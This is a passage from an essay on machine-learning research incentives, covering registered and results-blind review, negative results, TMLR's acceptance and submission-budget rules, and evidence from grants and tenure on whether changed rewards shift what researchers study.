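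The researcher could still register the last step, the comparison with the baseline. The design is fixed after 200 attempts, so the researcher can name the datasets, the tuning budget and the number of training runs in advance. This would prevent many of the tricks that Leech and colleagues list, such as choosing the benchmark or the random seed afterwards.

However, a machine-learning researcher could easily cheat by running the experiment on a public dataset in an afternoon and writing the plan afterwards. This is harder in psychology, where researchers have to recruit people before there are any data. A plan is more believable if somebody else holds the test photographs, or if nobody has taken them yet.

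Results-blind review avoids the delay because authors finish the study before submitting it, and reviewers then decide without seeing the results. At least 13 journals had adopted it by 2021, mainly in psychology and management. It would suit machine learning better than a full Registered Report, and a conference could try it by asking authors to upload a second copy of the paper with the scores removed. Reviewers would see the design too late to improve it. Authors could still choose favourable random seeds, but they would have less reason to, because no reviewer could reject a paper for missing the state of the art.

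### What a published failure is worth

Karl and colleagues want more negative results published, without requiring anyone to register a plan. They define a negative result as a failure to show that a method performs significantly better than existing ones on a relevant set of problems. The method may be new, like the 79% recogniser, or an established one that does worse than people expected. They think papers about established methods are already easier to publish, and cite a 1994 study by Bengio and colleagues that explained why some neural networks were so hard to train.

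Their main argument is that laboratories waste effort repeating one another's unpublished failures, as in the beak-detector example. They also doubt that predictive performance is a good guide to usefulness. They cite a review of 2,212 studies that used machine learning to detect COVID-19 or predict its course, which examined the 62 most promising and found no model fit for clinical use. They conjecture that researchers avoid speculative ideas because ideas that don't improve performance are rewarded so little.

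Karl and colleagues admit that reviewers have rejected some of their papers for uncompetitive results. Unlike TMLR, they would publish a failed new method only if it seemed likely to have enough impact. The NeurIPS category for negative results is stricter still, because it requires the result to be surprising.

It is hard to establish that an idea has failed, because a negative result may only reflect poor tuning. In the simulation by Bouthillier and colleagues, comparisons of single runs missed about 75% of worthwhile improvements. If a quarter of all new ideas help, an idea that gets a negative result from such a comparison still has about a 22% chance of helping, so other researchers learn almost nothing from the result. With repeated runs, which missed about 30%, the chance falls to about 10%.

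A journal that accepts negative results on soundness alone therefore has to be strict about what authors claim from them. A report that one run showed no gain needs little evidence but helps hardly anyone. To claim that beak detectors don't help, authors need repeated runs, fair tuning and a statistical test that can support the absence of an effect. Chambers and Tzavella give reviewers similar advice, because a non-significant result on an ordinary test doesn't show that there is no effect.

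It is also unclear how many researchers would write such papers, since writing up a failure properly takes time they could spend on something that works. Karl and colleagues note that an online journal for negative results in language processing and machine learning has seen little activity in recent years, though a NeurIPS workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" was still active in 2023.

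### Losing a filter and gaining more papers

Publishing everything sound would give readers less help in choosing what to read. Machine-learning researchers have already lost much of that help, since they find most new work as preprints, before any reviewer has approved it, so a check on soundness would be an improvement for them. Employers and grant panels would lose more, because an acceptance at TMLR shows that a paper is correct but not that anyone thought highly of it. Some universities did not count TMLR papers at first, because the journal was missing from the indexes they use. Scopus, one of the main indexes, approved it in January 2025.

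TMLR judges a paper's importance separately from whether to publish it. Its editors can give accepted papers certifications, such as Featured, which is for work that would probably earn a special presentation at a leading conference. TMLR describes the contributions of Featured papers as novel and significant, so novelty still counts towards this certification. In 2024 it also certified 22 papers for reproducing earlier work, up from 8 the year before.

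The other worry is that this policy would increase the number of papers. A journal that accepts anything sound can grow very large, and PLOS ONE published more than 30,000 papers in 2013. The policy also changes the calculation in two ways for a doctoral student choosing between four quick papers and one careful one. The calculation here assumes that each quick paper is sound enough to have TMLR's average 69% chance of acceptance.

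| Four quick papers, up to four attempts each | 25% chance per attempt | 69% chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Expected acceptances | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Expected submissions to review | 10.9 | 5.7 |

Reviewers have about half as much to read because they don't see the same papers again and again. But the student gets four publications for a year of hurried work and only one for the careful paper, so the reward for volume is greater than before. Careless papers would do worse, but the rule wouldn't discourage quick work that is correct and trivial.

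TMLR therefore limits submissions. Shah (2026), one of its editors-in-chief, explains the method in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* Each author has a yearly budget of 2 (or 4 for reviewers and editors), and a paper with *a* authors costs each of them

1 / (1 + 1/2^*p* + 1/3^*p* + … + 1/*a*^*p*).

TMLR lets someone who always writes alone submit two papers a year, and someone who always writes in groups of nine submit nine, which makes *p* about 0.54. A paper with three authors then counts as about 0.45 toward each author's yearly limit. The student and two colleagues could submit their four quick papers, but if one were rejected, they couldn't resubmit it until the next year. At a 69% acceptance rate, they could expect about 2.8 acceptances.

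The formula is a compromise between fairness to large groups and protection against padding, which means adding authors who did no work. Shah proves that padding gains a lead author nothing if *p* is 1, assuming that each author's credit shrinks in a certain way as the list grows. Under the same assumption, at TMLR's setting, a lead author who added eight names to every paper could collect credit worth 3.2 solo papers a year instead of 2. The eight added authors would have to use their own budgets on these papers, which should limit the practice.

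The number of reviewers is the tighter constraint. TMLR had 2,026 in late 2024, slightly fewer than a year earlier, while submissions had grown by half. If TMLR had received all 21,575 papers that went to NeurIPS in 2025, each reviewer would have had to write about 32 reviews. A venue of that size would need the conferences' reviewers too.

### Bringing journal papers back to the conference

Publishing a sound but unfashionable paper doesn't get anyone to read it. Conferences have tried to help by inviting authors of journal papers to present their work. In August 2022, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR announced a joint track for papers from the older *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). ICLR (2023) separately invited authors of TMLR papers with the highest certifications, and the conference included 75 more TMLR papers in 2025. TMLR joined the shared track in October 2025. In 2026, NeurIPS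 is presenting 64 papers from TMLR, 16 from JMLR and 8 from the *Annals of Statistics*.

Under ICML's rules for the joint track, these authors get a poster but no place in the conference proceedings. That may satisfy authors who want an audience more than those whose employers count NeurIPS papers. TMLR doesn't accept expanded versions of conference papers, so authors can't publish the same work in both places.

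The track also brings back some of the selection that TMLR gave up. The conferences don't review the papers again, but a TMLR paper needs a certification to be eligible. Most eligible papers are certified because the reviewers and the action editor, who are largely the same people who review for conferences, thought the work suitable for one. The 64 papers equal about 7% of TMLR's output in 2024, though ICML and ICLR can take others. The 79% recogniser could well pass TMLR's two questions but miss the certification because a reviewer thought a conference audience would want a better score.

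The joint track has room to be less selective. It can take up to 150 papers at each conference, and NeurIPS has filled only 88 places this year, even if papers from the *Annals of Statistics* count towards the limit. NeurIPS could give some of the remaining 62 places to randomly chosen TMLR papers that have no certification, and see whether people stop at their posters.

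## Whether changed rewards change what researchers study

TMLR can publish the 79% recogniser once someone has built it, but its rules may not lead anyone to build one. This matters to critics of SOTA-chasing because a journal can't publish ideas that nobody has tried. The best evidence that researchers choose different projects when their rewards change comes from grants and permanent jobs, mostly outside machine learning. Both are much larger rewards than a journal or conference can offer.

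### Selecting papers and starting projects

Suppose researchers in one area start 100 projects a year, of which 80 refine a familiar method and 20 test a new idea. A conference used to accept 30% of the refinements and 10% of the new ideas. Under new criteria, it accepts 25% of the refinements and 30% of the new ideas.

| | Refinements started | New ideas started | Refinements accepted | New ideas accepted | New ideas as a share of accepted papers |
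|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old criteria | 80 | 20 | 24 | 2 | 8% |
| New criteria, same projects | 80 | 20 | 20 | 6 | 23% |
| New criteria, different projects | 60 | 40 | 15 | 12 | 44% |

The new criteria triple the share of new ideas even if nobody changes plans. If researchers also start twice as many projects on new ideas, the share nearly doubles again. Someone who saw only the accepted papers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from each cause.

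Submission counts can also mislead. As with the NeurIPS datasets track, some of the extra papers may be old work, or work that would otherwise have been submitted elsewhere.

Separating the causes would require a record of projects from the day they start, including abandoned ones. Grant applications, thesis proposals, the dates of the first code files and regular surveys could each supply part of it. If acceptances change but submissions don't, the conference is choosing differently from the same papers. When submissions change but new projects don't, researchers are submitting work they would have done anyway. The criteria have changed what people study only if researchers under the new criteria start different projects than similar researchers whose criteria stayed the same.

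### Funding that forgives early failure

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding American biomedical scientists. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, mostly gave grants for particular projects. Scientists had to plan their experiments far ahead, and a project that failed within three to five years put the next grant at risk. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit organisation, chose people instead of projects. It usually appointed them for five years, let them abandon unpromising work, and funded them for two more years if it ended the appointment.

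The comparison tests Manso's theory of how to reward a researcher who can either repeat a method with known results or try one that will probably fail. Paying for each success favours the known method, so a funder who wants to encourage experiments should forgive early failure and reward later success. HHMI roughly did this, ending 15.5% of appointments at the first review, where a scientist's recent output made no clear difference, and 28.3% of the remaining appointments at the second, where it did.

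Azoulay and colleagues started with 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 393 early-career prize winners, who still depended on other grants, especially from the NIH. They dropped 49 people who had no good match in the other group, then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists in earlier successes, funding, type of laboratory and other characteristics.

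| Outcome after appointment | HHMI's scientists relative to prize winners |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Papers among the most-cited 5% | +55% |
| Papers among the most-cited 1% | +97% |
| "Flops", which did worse than the scientist's least successful earlier paper | +35% |
| Average age of the papers' subject keywords | −3% |

We would expect both more hits and more flops from people who took bigger risks. The flops are also hard to explain if HHMI merely picked scientists who were about to do well. The sample is small, though, and the true increase in papers among the top 1% could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to about 215%.

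The evidence that HHMI's scientists changed direction is weaker than the evidence that they succeeded. A keyword's age is the time since it first appeared in the medical literature, which averaged 23 years. The keywords on their papers were only about eight months, or 3%, newer than those on the prize winners' papers. About 8.5% of the keywords on their later papers had appeared on their earlier ones, compared with 10.4% for the prize winners. Both differences are in the predicted direction, but neither suggests that HHMI's scientists took up a radically different kind of research.

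The weakest assumption is that the prize winners show what HHMI's scientists would have done without the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues can't rule out that HHMI's jury, which examined candidates' future plans, recognised people who were already about to branch out. They also can't fully separate the effect of the forgiving rules from that of the generous budgets. HHMI's scientists published no more papers per dollar of funding than NIH-funded scientists did.

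Some scientists take risks without this protection. In 1980 NIH reviewers advised Mario Capecchi to drop a plan for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, and when he applied for renewal four years later, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize in 2007. By his own account, his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if the project had failed, and a more cautious scientist might have followed the advice.

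### The price of a new topic

HHMI let scientists choose their own direction, but funders can also set aside money for research on particular subjects. Myers (2020) studied NIH calls of this kind in *The Elasticity of Science*. The data cover about 140,000 scientists who could have applied and 20.2 million scientist-call pairs. In a typical pair, the chance that the scientist applied was about 1 in 1,800.

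For each pair of scientist and call, Myers measured how closely the call resembled the scientist's earlier papers, giving more weight to rare topics that both mentioned. Similarity affected applications much more than money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reproduces a chart in which being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

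Persuading a scientist to move one standard deviation further from earlier work took about four times as much expected funding. An early abstract of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gave the figure as an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a smaller step than it sounds. In an example from Myers, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The extra money would persuade the scientist to test a vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus next, rather than a dengue vaccine in monkeys.

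The estimate assumes that the topics of these calls were about as attractive as other topics, apart from their distance from a scientist's past work. This is doubtful because NIH staff said they used the calls to fill gaps where the agency had no active grants. If scientists had avoided those topics for other reasons, part of the money compensated them for working on an unattractive topic, and the estimate overstates the cost of changing topics. Lobbying for particular diseases may have had the opposite effect by directing calls towards promising topics.

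Researchers also have a good reason to keep working on the same subjects. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, examined millions of papers and patents and found that the impact of new work falls steeply the further researchers move from their previous work. This is a correlation, and some people may change subject because their old work was going badly. But researchers who expect fewer citations after changing subject will want some other reward for doing so.

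Changing topic is probably easier in machine learning. A biomedical laboratory may need equipment that costs more than $100,000, while a machine-learning student can download a new set of photographs in minutes. Critics of SOTA-chasing also don't necessarily want people to change topic. Someone who has worked on bird recognition for years can try an unfamiliar principle on the same birds. Myers's results give reason to doubt that a call for papers will attract many people to a distant subject, but they don't measure how readily researchers would try a new idea within a familiar one.

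### What professors do after tenure

Tenure gives a professor a permanent job after a probationary period of several years. If fear of failure keeps researchers on safe projects, they should take more risks once they have tenure. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024), Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues followed 12,611 American researchers in 15 disciplines. Their main data cover people who received tenure between 2012 and 2015, with at least five years of papers before and after.

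Publication rates rose steeply during probation and typically peaked the year before tenure. Afterwards they fell in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science, and stayed high in the other ten disciplines. About two-thirds of professors took up at least one new topic within five years, and about a third dropped at least one old topic. Almost all kept working on at least one earlier topic.

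After tenure, professors' papers also became more novel, as measured by unusual combinations of earlier work. Professors tended to publish their most novel papers after tenure, according to Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work*. But a smaller share of their papers were hits, which Tripodi and colleagues define as the most-cited 5% in their subfield and year. Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* reports that professors typically published their single most-cited paper before tenure.

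The weakest assumption is that careers would have continued smoothly without the change of contract. Universities grant tenure to people who have recently done well, and some of that success is luck, so their next five years would look worse on average even if tenure had no effect. Tripodi and colleagues show that the break in publication rates comes at tenure whether a professor gets it six or fourteen years after the doctorate. This makes age an unlikely explanation, but a lucky run before tenure would also end around the tenure date, so the check can't rule out luck as part of the reason for the drop in hits.

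Luck explains the rise in novelty less easily, though novelty was already increasing with time. The finding about new topics is harder to interpret, because most researchers probably take up something new within five years with or without a permanent job. Also, because papers take time, many published in the first year or two after tenure must come from projects that began before it.

HHMI's scientists became more likely to write highly cited papers, while newly tenured professors became less likely to. One possible reason is that HHMI's protection was temporary and ended with a demanding second review, whereas tenured professors face no comparable test. Manso's theory requires both tolerance of early failure and a reward for later success, and tenure mainly provides the tolerance. HHMI also chose from an unusually accomplished group and gave its scientists more money, so the rules may not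 explain the whole difference.

A conference that stopped asking for good benchmark scores would tolerate failure without adding a reward for eventual success. Several conferences already give an award to papers from about ten years earlier that proved important, but so few papers win that hardly any student would plan a project around it.

### Why a review form is a weaker incentive

A conference offers an author one publication, while a funder can pay for a laboratory and a university can offer a career. Suppose a student must choose between a refinement with a 30% chance of acceptance and an untested idea with a 10% chance of working. If the idea works, the paper has an 80% chance of acceptance. If it fails, the paper has a 5% chance under the old criteria and a 30% chance under the new ones.

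The table counts an ordinary acceptance as one unit of credit with employers.

| What the student expects | Refinement | Untested idea |
|---|---|---|
| Old criteria | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| New criteria, and all reviewers follow them | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| New criteria, and half the reviews follow them | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| New criteria, all reviewers follow them, but employers give half credit for a failed idea | 0.30 | 0.22 |

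The new criteria change the student's choice only if reviewers follow them and employers value the resulting paper. Even if every reviewer follows them, employers would have to give a paper about a failed idea at least 81% of the usual credit for the student to choose differently. Conferences have some control over reviewers but very little over employers.

The student also has to believe that the rule will last. HHMI's scientists published at about the same rate as the comparison group for three years and pulled ahead only after four or five. Conference program chairs usually serve for a year, and their successors can drop a contribution type before a long project is ready. A Registered Report solves this problem because the journal commits to a specific study before the results exist. This commitment is the closest publishing comes to HHMI's tolerance of failure.

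However, a conference may not need to offer much to change what researchers study. Many students may be nearly indifferent between two projects, and a slightly better chance of acceptance could decide which one they choose. A rule at NeurIPS also affects tens of thousands of authors, many more than a fellowship could support. National rewards for publication changed how many papers universities produced, so researchers do respond to rewards. But those rewards involved money or jobs, and the evidence on them is more about the number and quality of papers than the choice of subject.

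Grants and tenure show that incentives can influence what researchers study, but they don't show how large an effect review criteria would have. Even a small effect might be worthwhile across many authors, especially since changing a review form takes little work.

### What conferences can't control

Companies strongly influence which skills students learn. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that nearly 70% of new AI PhD graduates went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Students who want these jobs have a reason to study the methods companies already use, whatever conferences reward. Company managers can also redirect a whole research group within days and don't have to publish the results.

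Computing resources also affect what researchers study. Ahmed and colleagues found that the models companies built in 2021 were on average 29 times as large as those from universities. Telling reviewers to accept small experiments doesn't give a student the computing time for a large one. Existing chips and software also suit today's networks, so an unfamiliar design may run slowly until someone spends months on the engineering. Familiar designs would keep this advantage even if every reviewer preferred new ideas.

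Preprints help people whose ideas reviewers reject, but they also let readers keep rewarding record scores after a conference has stopped doing so. A record score fits in a short online post, and people outside the field can appreciate it. It takes longer to explain that a bird recogniser loses its advantage when someone shuffles the pictures. Changes to the review form will matter even less if the preprint has already led to a job offer for its author.

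These pressures may have narrowed the field. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), by Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos, found that the diversity of topics in AI papers on arXiv had stagnated in the preceding years. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than academic papers and had more influence. Company researchers specialised in deep learning that needed a lot of data and computing.

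Conference reviewers had not selected these preprints, so rejection can't directly explain the pattern. Rejection could still have an indirect effect, because many authors post papers they wrote for a conference. The study also ends before ChatGPT and the boom in language models, so it doesn't cover current research.

More recent evidence is mixed. Koch and Peterson's account of a deep-learning monoculture suggests that researchers still rely on a narrow range of methods. But topics such as test-time scaling grew very quickly among the ICLR papers that Xu and colleagues studied, so machine-learning researchers can evidently change subject within a few years when many others are doing so. A field can also study many topics with few methods. Much of the work on test-time scaling and mathematical reasoning, for example, uses the same kind of language model.

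Llion Jones is one of the eight researchers who in 2017 introduced the transformer, the network design behind most large language models. At a TED AI conference in October 2025, he complained that research had narrowed even though the field had more money and talent than ever. He blamed pressure from investors and researchers' fear that rivals would overtake them. According to Jones, the transformer grew out of informal conversations at Google, where his group could follow an idea without pressure from management.

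Jones co-founded Sakana AI, a company that explores alternatives to current methods, so he has a stake in this argument. His example also weakens the case for having conferences ignore performance, because the transformer paper reported record translation scores and the NeurIPS reviewers saw the idea only after it had worked. If Jones is right about the idea's origin, his employer's patience mattered at the start of the project, while the conference's criteria could have mattered only at the end.

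### A trial that measures project choice

Funders have begun to test their own rules. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes that a British government unit founded in 2024 has produced evidence on awarding some grants partly at random and on letting applicants review one another's proposals. Myers (2023), in *Experimentation at NIH*, argues that the NIH has funded many important experiments but hasn't embraced experiments on its own policies. Machine-learning conferences have more experience with such tests. NeurIPS has twice sent papers to two committees, and ICML has randomly assigned rules on language models. But researchers had already written their papers before those experiments began, so the results don't show whether different rewards would change what researchers study.

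To study how review criteria affect project choice, a conference would have to announce them much earlier. It could pair subject areas with similar size, growth and past acceptance rates, then choose one from each pair at random. About two years before the deadline, the chairs would announce that reviewers in the chosen areas will judge new ideas on originality and soundness, whatever their benchmark scores. The other areas would keep the ordinary criteria. The promise should cover at least three annual meetings so that slow projects can benefit.

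The chairs should also keep the overall acceptance rate the same in both groups. If it became easier to get papers accepted in the chosen areas, researchers might move there for that reason alone. The trial would then measure the effect of a higher acceptance rate instead of the effect of different criteria.

Before the announcement, the organisers would recruit researchers and assign each one to an area based on their past papers. They would count each researcher in that original area for the whole trial, even if the researcher later moved. Otherwise, bold researchers could make the new criteria look effective just by moving into the chosen areas with projects they would have started anyway.

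Every six months, participants would briefly describe the projects they had started and the ones they had dropped. People who didn't know which criteria applied would then judge whether each project refined a familiar method or tested a new idea. Participants might describe ordinary projects as bold, so the organisers should compare some descriptions with dated code and experiment plans. The organisers would need to keep this material confidential, because few researchers would reveal an unpublished idea to possible competitors.

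The number of areas matters as much as the number of researchers, because people in the same area tend to make similar choices. Let *p* be the usual share of projects that test new ideas, *n* the number of researchers under each set of criteria, *m* the number per area, and *ρ* the correlation between the choices of two researchers in the same area. With one project per researcher, the smallest difference that the trial would detect about 80% of the time is roughly

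2.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*).

If 20% of projects usually test new ideas and *ρ* is 0.02, a trial with 60 areas and 50 researchers in each could detect a rise of about 6 percentage points. This is a large change to expect from a review form. The trial could easily miss a smaller effect, so a null result would be evidence only against a large one.

Researchers who work in several areas cause another difficulty. The bird student might move a bold idea from image recognition, which kept the old criteria, to robotics, which got the new ones. The number of bold projects would then rise in robotics and fall in image recognition, with no change in the total. Combining areas that share many authors would reduce this problem but leave fewer groups to compare. With the same 3,000 researchers in 20 groups, the smallest detectable rise would be about 8 points.

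The organisers should keep following the projects for at least five years after the announcement, given how long HHMI's scientists took to pull ahead. They should also record which ideas other researchers managed to reproduce and use, since newly tenured professors wrote more novel papers but fewer successful ones. The lists of abandoned projects could be useful sooner. If researchers under the new criteria don't start more bold projects but do finish more of them, the conference has persuaded people to continue work they used to give up.
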